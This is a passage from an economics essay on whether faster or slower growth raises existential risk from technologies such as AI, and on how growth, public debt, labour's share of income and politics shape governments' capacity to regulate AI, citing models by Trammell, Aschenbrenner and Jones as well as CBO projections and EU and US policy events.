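| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over a century | Over a millennium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

If the yearly risk instead starts at 0.1% and falls by 2% a year, the total risk over all future time is only about 5%. If it falls by 1% a year, the total is about 10%.

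Economists often take the 0.1% figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change, but nobody has measured it. The combined risk from natural dangers such as asteroids is much smaller. An estimate based on the history of humans and other mammals puts it below one in 870,000 a year.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that long stagnation is dangerous because risk accumulates. He compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without a rope, who will eventually tire and fall if she stays where she is. He considers stagnation a real possibility because ideas are getting harder to find and populations may shrink. *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, similarly argues that a society that stopped growing now would be stuck at a high level of risk.

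One objection is that risk can fall even if technology stops advancing. Countries can dismantle warheads or ban dangerous experiments without inventing anything. MacAskill's comparison also holds only if the top of the cliff is safe and climbing is less dangerous than waiting, which may be false if the next technology is more dangerous than all the existing ones.

A third objection is that growth is more likely to slow than to stop, since technology keeps advancing even when research effort doesn't grow. MacAskill's argument is therefore a strong case against stagnation that lasts many centuries, but a much weaker one against a decade or two of slower growth.

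### How wealth could make people more careful

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell, an economist then at Oxford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, of the investment firm Situational Awareness, ask when faster growth lowers total risk. They start with a world in which the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. A growing society passes through each level once, so

total risk = sum over all levels of (yearly risk at that level × years spent there)

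If technology advances twice as fast, people spend half as long at each level of technology and face half the total risk. The yearly risk may rise sooner but also falls sooner. If advanced technology never becomes safe, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, and faster growth can only make it happen sooner.

This doesn't explain why risk would ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a choice between consumption and safety:

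yearly risk = k × A^a × x^b

A is the level of technology, which also sets the most people could consume. They consume a share x of that and give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning risky products. The constant k sets the scale, and a and b determine how strongly risk responds to technology and to consumption.

In the simulation, a is 1 and b is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the yearly risk doubles. If they keep consumption at its old level and spend the whole gain on safety, x falls to one half and the risk halves. Holding consumption steady lowers the risk only if b is larger than a. Otherwise, people could lower the risk only by consuming less and less.

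Richer people are willing to give up more for safety because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. The parameter γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. When consumption doubles, that value is divided by 2^γ, so it halves if γ is 1 and falls to a quarter if γ is 2.

If γ is above 1, even a 1% rise in consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer, while the value of surviving approaches a fixed level. A government that weighs consumption against survival will therefore accept less and less risk. If γ is 1 or below, the risk doesn't fall fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence that γ is above 1.

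Faster growth therefore lowers total risk in their model if γ is above 1, b is larger than a, and governments balance consumption against safety in this way. Yearly risk rises at first, because people are too poor to sacrifice much for safety, and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer.

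The simulation sets γ at 1.5, technology growth at 2% a year and today's yearly risk at 0.1%. In it, the risk peaks at about 0.16% around 2049, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises this chance by about 0.7 percentage points, and halting all progress for ten years would lower it by a similar amount. A short pause would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced some particular danger by even one percentage point.

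Permanently slow growth is a bigger problem in the model. If technology grew in proportion to t^k, where t is time, survival would require

k > (b + γ − 1) / ((b − a) × (γ − 1))

With the simulation's values, catastrophe can be avoided indefinitely only if k is above 5. Additive growth of the kind Philippon describes has a k of 1, so a catastrophe would eventually happen even if technology never stopped improving. But that could take many thousands of years, and the result assumes that risk falls only as fast as wealth rises.

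The model also requires society to spend a growing share of its potential consumption on safety, approaching 100% in the long run. As a result, long-run consumption grows by only 0.8% a year, while technology grows by 2%. Voters seem unlikely to accept this, especially if the danger never becomes visible.

### When faster growth adds to the danger

Some risks come from developing a technology rather than from having it. Suppose scientists plan ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is just under 10% whether they take ten years or a hundred. Slowing down reduces this risk only if they cancel some experiments or use the extra time to make them safer.

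Speed matters if it makes each experiment more dangerous, perhaps because fewer people have time to check it. If the yearly risk rises with the square of the pace, doubling the pace makes each year four times as dangerous but halves the years needed to run the same experiments, so the total risk doubles.

Both kinds of risk may exist at once. The table shows a made-up example in which humanity needs 100 years of progress at today's pace to reach safety. Existing technology adds a risk of 0.1% a year. Developing new technology adds 0.2% a year at today's pace, and that risk rises with the square of the pace.

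| Pace compared with today | Years needed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 400 | 36% |
| One half | 200 | 26% |
| 0.7 times | 143 | 25% |
| The same | 100 | 26% |
| Double | 50 | 36% |

The safest pace here is about 70% of today's. If development added only 0.05% a year at today's pace, the safest pace would be about 1.4 times today's. Nobody knows the real figures, so the theory alone can't show whether the world is moving too fast or too slowly.

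In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. This is an argument against permanent stagnation, but the safest rate could still be well below the present one.

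The argument for having more time is strongest if safety depends on time instead of wealth, because faster growth can then be more dangerous. If a treaty takes thirty years to negotiate and enforce however rich the countries are, faster growth can bring the danger before the treaty is ready. In an example from the 2024 paper, safety improves on a fixed schedule while technology speeds up, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero.

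Rivalry between countries also weakens the case for growth. A commenter in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected to an early draft, arguing that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. The 2024 model still has a single planner who acts for everyone. In reality, a country with a tenth of the world's people gets only about a tenth of the benefit when it pays to protect humanity, so it will tend to spend too little.

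Even at home, governments don't seem to spend as the model assumes. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even without giving enormous weight to future generations. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could make slower growth safer. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether governments become more careful as their citizens get richer.

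### How much extinction risk faster growth is worth

People might accept some extra risk in return for much higher incomes. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% or 2% chance of human extinction each year people use it. He calls these risks "completely made up" and uses them to show how the trade-off works.

Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. It is worth using AI for longer as long as

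yearly risk × value of a year of life < growth rate

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. With a 1% risk, the left side is 6%, which is less than 10%, so people should start using AI. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and they should stop when its value reaches ten years of consumption. With a 2% risk, the left side is already 12%, so they should never start.

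| γ | Rise in consumption before stopping, 1% yearly risk | Years of use | Total extinction risk accepted | Risk accepted if the yearly risk is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% | None |
| 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% | None |
| 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% | None |

The accepted risk drops from 33% to 4% when γ rises from 1 to 2, because extra consumption then loses value much faster. With a γ of 2, even infinite consumption raises well-being only from 6 units to 7 on Jones's scale, so a person offered infinite wealth should refuse any gamble with more than a one in seven chance of extinction. Well-being has no upper limit when γ is 1, so a large enough fortune would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

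In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar conclusion for scenarios in which AI takes over important decisions from people. If the extinction risk can't be removed entirely, a planner may prefer to give up transformative AI altogether. They find that this preference can reverse only if well-being can grow without limit.

Slower growth may make people less cautious about AI by keeping them poorer. With a γ of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption. That person would accept even the 2% yearly risk for about five years, while the average American would refuse it.

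In Jones's simple model, consumption would never grow if people stopped using AI. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post, points out that growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting a high risk. If the economy would grow by 2% anyway, AI adds only 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10. If other technology would eventually bring the same wealth, AI would mostly bring it sooner, but extinction would still be permanent.

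The one major exception Jones finds is AI that helps people live longer. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI doubled everyone's remaining life expectancy, someone who cared only about their own expected years of life would accept up to a 50% chance of dying. Someone who also cared about future generations would accept a smaller risk, because those generations would never exist if everyone died.

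### How much to spend on making AI safer

Society can also pay to reduce the risk of AI instead of accepting or refusing it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million at which American policymakers typically value one life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that amount would justify spending around 5% of GDP a year.

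Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because people would have stayed at home to some extent even without government policy. But it shows that rich societies will bear large costs when they recognise a danger.

The 5% figure holds only if the money would remove the whole risk. Spending that removed only half the risk would be worth half as much. Jones therefore also models how effective the spending might be, and finds that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing. Spending 1% for twenty years would cost each American close to $20,000. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending would have to reduce each person's risk of death by about 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile.

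Nobody knows whether it would achieve that, because AI safety research has no measurable track record of preventing catastrophes. In a 2026 talk, Jones proposed a more modest budget of a third of 1% of American GDP, or about $100 billion. He noted that AI companies don't bear the full cost of the risks they create and raised the idea of taxing AI chips to pay for safety work. Such a tax would also slow AI a little, without deliberately slowing the rest of the economy.

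### Why AI's harms could arrive before its benefits

Jones argues in "A.I. and Our Economic Future" that weak links may delay AI's benefits while bringing its harms forward. Faster growth requires AI to take over nearly all essential tasks, but an attacker may need to disrupt only one. He gives the example of a hacker who uses AI to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

The weak-link formula shows how lopsided this is. Suppose an economy has twenty equally important tasks and a σ of 0.5. Making one task infinitely productive raises total output by about 5%, while cutting one task's output by 90% lowers total output by about 31%.

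But attackers have weak links too. A person who wants to release a virus still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and AI that finds flaws in software can help the software's owners fix them. The early danger depends on whether attack or defence has more tasks that AI can't do. Slow economic growth isn't evidence that AI is safe, because its most dangerous abilities could improve long before it has much effect on GDP.

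### Slowing one technology without slowing the economy

Most of the arguments for more time concern particular technologies, so they don't require slower growth overall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of supporting vaccines while discouraging technology that makes it easier to engineer viruses. Doing both could reduce the risk of a pandemic more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Jones similarly argued in a 2016 paper that richer societies may want to shift innovation towards technologies that save lives.

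The argument that faster growth lowers risk also depends on dangerous and protective technologies speeding up together. It doesn't cover a boom that makes AI more powerful without advancing safety research. A government could therefore accept the general case for growth and still want to slow AI.

Suppose developing advanced AI carries a one-off 10% risk of catastrophe, and successful AI would immediately end all other existential risks. If those other risks amount to 0.1% a year, delaying AI by ten years adds about one percentage point of risk. The delay improves the odds of survival if it lowers the risk from AI to below about 9%. This comparison leaves out the ten extra years people would wait for better medicine and higher incomes.

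A general slowdown would be a poor way to get that time. In the earlier illustration, where AI spending has a ceiling, twenty years of 2% GDP growth instead of 5% would delay AI by less than two years, unless chip research also slowed. The economy would be little more than half as large as it would have been at 5%, leaving much less money for safety.

Slowing one technology has its own problems. AI has many uses, so a broad restriction could also hold back medical research and the detection of new viruses. A narrow restriction, such as a limit on the largest training runs, would do less damage to other work but might miss dangerous systems that need fewer chips. If only one country slowed down, its rivals could overtake it, and the world would gain little time. A delay also helps only if people use it to reduce the risk. If developers kept buying chips during a pause and nobody improved the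 safeguards, AI could advance faster after the pause and be no safer.

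## How growth affects governments' ability to oversee AI

Limits on AI protect people only if a government can write them, employ people who understand the technology, and enforce them against very rich companies. Economic growth affects that ability because it supplies tax revenue and shapes what voters will accept. If AI itself drives the growth, lawmakers also have less time to act.

### What slower productivity growth does to public debt

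The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress, has repeatedly estimated how federal debt would change if, for thirty years, TFP grew half a percentage point a year faster or slower than CBO expects. The 2023 figures below come from CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios*. The 2024 figures come from CBO's outlook for that year and a summary by the think tank American Action Forum, and the 2025 figures come from The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025).

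| Edition | Final year | Debt as expected, % of GDP | With slower TFP growth | With faster TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2053 | 181 | 228 | 137 |
| 2024 | 2054 | 166 | 211 | – |
| 2025 | 2055 | 156 | – | 113 |

In each edition, half a point of growth changes the final debt by about 45% of GDP. Much of this comes from the change in GDP itself. In the 2024 edition, slower growth leaves output about 14% smaller by 2054, which would raise the debt ratio from 166% to about 193% even if the debt stayed the same. The other 18 points come from extra borrowing, because lower incomes bring in less tax while most of the government's commitments remain. Interest rates also end up half a point lower, which keeps the debt from rising further.

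Federal debt was about 99% of GDP in 2025, and CBO now expects it to reach 175% by 2056, according to CRFB's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook*. If the earlier pattern holds, the 2056 figure would be roughly 130% if TFP growth were half a percentage point faster, or 220% if it were half a point slower. CBO assumes that AI will add only about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, according to Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026).

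These effects build up slowly. In CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026), four unfavourable scenarios each add $166 billion to $379 billion to a ten-year deficit of $24.4 trillion. The scenarios assume small changes, but even five times the largest effect would increase the deficit by less than 8%. Weak productivity would therefore constrain public spending over decades, while governments have to decide on the first rules for advanced AI within a few years.

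Faster growth wouldn't necessarily give regulators more money. Advisor Perspectives' *One Way to Ease the US Debt Crisis?* (2025) cites a warning from Deutsche Bank economists that politicians may spend the gains on further giveaways. American AI bodies depend on discretionary spending, which Congress votes on each year. Swagel's *Testimony About the Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) explains that CBO projects this spending to grow more slowly than GDP, falling to 4.8% of GDP by 2036, barely more than the 4.6% spent on interest.

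Pensions, health care and other mandatory programmes, together with interest, rise from 75% of the federal budget in 2026 to 80% in 2036, according to the House Budget Committee (2026). Total spending rises from $7.4 trillion to $11.4 trillion over that period. That leaves about $1.9 trillion for everything else in 2026 and $2.3 trillion in 2036, an increase that inflation of 2% a year would cancel out. New AI regulators would have to compete for this money with the armed forces, courts and science agencies.

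### When the gains go to capital

Rapid growth can also strain government budgets if income moves from wages to profits, because many countries tax wages more heavily than profits. The table shows an invented economy that taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 15%.

| Output | Labour share | Tax from labour | Tax from capital | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 18.0 | 6.0 | 24.0 |
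| 120 | 60% | 21.6 | 7.2 | 28.8 |
| 120 | 40% | 14.4 | 10.8 | 25.2 |
| 120 | 20% | 7.2 | 14.4 | 21.6 |

If the labour share falls from 60% to 40% while the economy grows by a fifth, the government gains little revenue. If the labour share falls to 20% with the same growth, revenue drops by a tenth, just when many displaced workers may need support.

The labour share in American businesses outside farming is already at its lowest since the series began in 1947. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the preliminary release for the third quarter, puts it at 53.0%. Output per hour rose 2.1% over the year, but hourly pay rose only 1.0% after inflation. The exact level of the labour share is uncertain because the underlying data are revised. GDN Online gave 52.9% for the second quarter before the autumn revision, which must have raised that figure for 53.0% to be a record low.

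AI can't be the main cause of a decline that has lasted for decades. GDN Online lists weaker trade unions and globalisation among the reasons. The decline hasn't visibly damaged federal finances. The House Budget Committee puts federal revenue at 17.5% of GDP in 2026, slightly above its fifty-year average of 17.3%. Some of that revenue comes from tariffs, and CRFB notes that CBO finished its estimates before the Supreme Court ruled many of the tariffs illegal.

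A rough calculation shows why the effect has been small. Businesses outside farming produce about 76% of GDP, or $24 trillion a year, so one percentage point of their income is about $240 billion. If the government taxes profits at a rate 15 percentage points lower than wages, as in the invented economy, it would lose $36 billion a year when that income shifts from wages to profits, less than 1% of federal revenue. Revenue would fall severely only if the labour share fell by tens of percentage points.

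Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider a fall of that size in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They suppose that machines can do virtually all economically valuable work, and divide the transition into two stages. In the first, AI displaces workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Governments could then rely mainly on taxing consumption, since people have to spend their income, whether from wages or shares, to benefit from it.

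The effects of such a tax depend on which uses of AI it covers. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) distinguishes AI services that people consume directly from AI that companies use as an investment. A tax on a household's AI tutor is a tax on consumption, while a tax on the AI that designs a factory makes the factory's products more expensive and leads companies to build less. A flat tax on every token or chip would apply to both uses.

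In the second stage, autonomous AI systems use a growing share of resources, so taxing human consumption is no longer enough. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing these systems to harvesting a natural resource. Suppose the systems own assets worth $100 billion that grow by 10% a year. A 2% annual tax on the assets would leave them growing by 8% a year, while an 8% tax would leave them growing by only 2%. The higher tax brings in four times as much at first, but after about 24 years the lower one brings in more each year. The best rate therefore depends on how much people value income now compared with later.

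The second stage is speculative, and it assumes that governments can still collect taxes from systems that control most of the economy. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, thinks fears for the tax base are probably overstated even for the first stage, and advises governments not to redesign taxes around an expected fall in labour income. The revenue figures support keeping taxes on wages for now, but there is reason to work out now how a replacement would operate, because a major tax reform can take longer than a rapid shift in income.

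### Whether AI bodies are short of money

Public AI bodies have far smaller budgets than the companies they study. The table uses official budgets and job advertisements from 2024 and 2025, so some figures may have risen since.

| Public body | Funding | Pay for technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | £65,000 to £145,000 a year |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million in 2024 | Federal ceiling of just under $200,000 a year |
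| European AI Office | €46.5 million to set it up | From around €4,000 a month |

Britain's institute is the best funded of the three, but its annual budget equals about an hour of the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan for 2026. Companies also pay much more than public bodies. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Some researchers accept much lower pay at public bodies in exchange for influence and a sense of purpose, but these bodies will struggle to keep people whom companies want to hire.

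Growth explains very little of this. If Britain's economy grew half a point more slowly for ten years, it would end up about 5% smaller. An institute whose budget followed GDP would have about £3 million less a year. Parliament could provide many times that amount without noticeably affecting taxes.

Comparing the countries also suggests that politics matters more than growth. Britain is poorer than the United States and its productivity has grown much more slowly since the financial crisis, yet it gave its institute more than fifty times as much relative to the size of its economy. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the American body belongs to a standards agency with other money for AI and can call on experts elsewhere in government.

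Governments could afford even a full AI regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration costs about $7 billion a year, and companies pay nearly half of that in fees. An AI agency of the same size would cost about 0.4% of federal discretionary spending, and a small fraction of the sums that Jones considered for AI safety. Slow growth could still weaken oversight indirectly, by reducing funding for the courts, police and universities that a regulator depends on. It is also hard for a government to raise pay for AI specialists while freezing everyone else's.

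### How stagnation could change politics

Benjamin Friedman, an economist at Harvard, argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that rising living standards make people more tolerant, more generous to the poor and more committed to democracy. People judge how well they are doing against their own past and against their neighbours. When most families are better off than they used to be, they mind less if others catch up. If incomes stagnate, people can feel successful only by getting ahead of others, and voters resist sharing with outsiders.

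In this theory, tolerance depends on growth, so a country can become less tolerant while it is still very rich. Friedman supported the theory with the history of the United States, Britain, France and Germany. In the United States, for example, the spread of segregation laws in the late nineteenth century coincided with hard times for farmers, while the civil rights laws of the 1960s came during a long boom.

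The Great Depression is an awkward case for his argument, as he acknowledged. It helped the Nazis take power in Germany, but Americans responded with Social Security and stronger rights for workers. China has grown very rapidly without becoming democratic. It is also easy to pick historical episodes that fit the argument when using only a handful.

*Going to Extremes* (2016), by Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, covers more than 800 elections in twenty rich countries since 1870. They found that far-right parties' share of the vote rose by about 30% on average after a financial crisis, for example from 10% to 13%, with no similar change after ordinary recessions. Economic trouble can therefore push voters towards extremes, but weak growth alone doesn't reliably do so.

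One possible mechanism is zero-sum thinking, the belief that one group can gain only at another's expense. Chinoy, Nunn, Sequeira and Stantcheva surveyed about 20,400 Americans for *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (2023) and found that those whose families had moved up economically tended to think less in these terms. In international survey data, people who had grown up during faster economic growth also tended to think this way less. This fits Friedman's account, although countries with fast and slow growth differ in many other ways, and beliefs formed in childhood would take decades to change a country's politics.

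If stagnation leads more people to think in zero-sum terms, it could increase public demand for control of AI while making the international cooperation that control requires harder to achieve. Zero-sum thinkers in the American survey were more likely to support both redistribution and restrictions on immigration. They might want strict rules and high taxes for AI companies if they think the companies' profits come at workers' expense. But they might also oppose an international agreement because they think any limit on their own country benefits its rivals.

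### Europe's postponed rules

Concern about weak growth can directly affect AI rules, as it has in the European Union. In his 2024 report, Draghi blamed part of Europe's technological lag on complicated regulation, including the EU's AI Act. In July 2025, the heads of more than forty European companies, among them Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. That September, Draghi called for a pause in its next stage, which covers high-risk systems. The European Commission proposed a delay two months later.

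The resulting law, known as the Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. It delays duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). High-risk systems include software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI safety components in machines. The law also bans AI-generated child abuse material and AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented.

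Supporters say companies can't comply with rules before they know what the rules require. The technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late, and several member states hadn't yet chosen the authorities to enforce the rules. The Commission also estimated that its wider package of digital reforms would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

Critics fear that a delay rewards the companies that lobbied for it and leaves people unprotected against unfair decisions in the meantime. More than 120 civil-society groups called the wider package the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history, though many of their objections concerned data protection. Delays can also penalise companies that prepared on time.

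The promised savings are too small to raise growth much. Even if companies saved all €5 billion in a single year, the savings would equal about 0.03% of the EU's output. The €5 billion also includes savings on privacy and cybersecurity rules, so postponing the AI duties would save less than that. A better argument for the delay is that uncertainty about the rules discourages investment, but this effect is much harder to measure.

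Weak growth only partly explains the delay. Slow growth didn't stop the EU from adopting the unusually strict AI Act in 2024, and the late standards would have caused trouble in a booming economy too. But Draghi's report made growth the main test for European policy, which turned a practical problem with deadlines into a case for loosening the rules. The delay also left most of the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models in place, so it is better evidence about oversight of AI in offices and public services than about oversight of the most powerful systems.

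### When AI advances faster than the law

A government with plenty of money can still regulate AI too slowly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. Under the Omnibus, the first duties for high-risk AI systems will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal.

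If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about 11-fold during a two-year legislative process. If it doubles every four months, as it has more recently, it grows 64-fold. Even if the process took only one year, AI could handle tasks eight times as long by the end of it at the faster pace. More money can pay for experts and inspectors, but it does little to shorten public consultations, parliamentary votes or court cases.

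Events in September 2026 brought this problem to the American government's attention. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

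ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The calls to slow down don't prove there is danger, since a company that is ahead may also have commercial reasons to want everyone to slow down. But companies whose revenue depends on better models rarely ask for limits on producing them.

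President Trump initially rejected binding limits (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, external auditors and board committees (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The same day, he promised never to "stifle" AI.

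The government produced the accord within 17 days of Amodei's essay, so it can act quickly when it doesn't have to pass a law. But because the accord isn't a law, companies can leave it whenever they like. A legislature can avoid some of this trade-off by passing a law that lets an agency update the details later. The AI Act, for example, allows the Commission to change the amount of training compute above which a model faces extra duties. This works only if lawmakers agree on the basic powers before they need them.

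Hopes for growth may have contributed to the American response, but a lack of money can't explain it, since the companies were rich and the economy was growing quickly. Kitco describes an AI productivity boost as central to the administration's case for lower interest rates. A government counting on AI to make its debt affordable has a financial reason not to slow AI down, and that reason gets stronger as the debt rises.

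### Which limit comes first in a slump and in a boom

In a stagnating economy, political pressure is likely to limit AI oversight before a lack of money does. Agencies that oversee AI cost little enough that governments could keep funding them through a decade of weak growth, but governments desperate for growth may postpone or weaken any rule that companies call a burden. Over several decades, public debt would matter more, because interest payments would leave less money for other government spending. Stagnation wouldn't necessarily give lawmakers much more time to regulate AI, either. AI could keep improving quickly for years while the rest of the economy didn't grow, as long as investors kept paying for chips.

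A boom driven by AI may raise tax revenue, but new systems could arrive faster than officials can test them or lawmakers can agree on powers to restrict them. If the boom also cuts labour's share of income by tens of percentage points, a shortage of money would limit oversight too, unless governments have already found ways to tax capital or consumption. If wages kept rising, governments would avoid that shortage, but regulators would still have to make in months decisions that now take them years.
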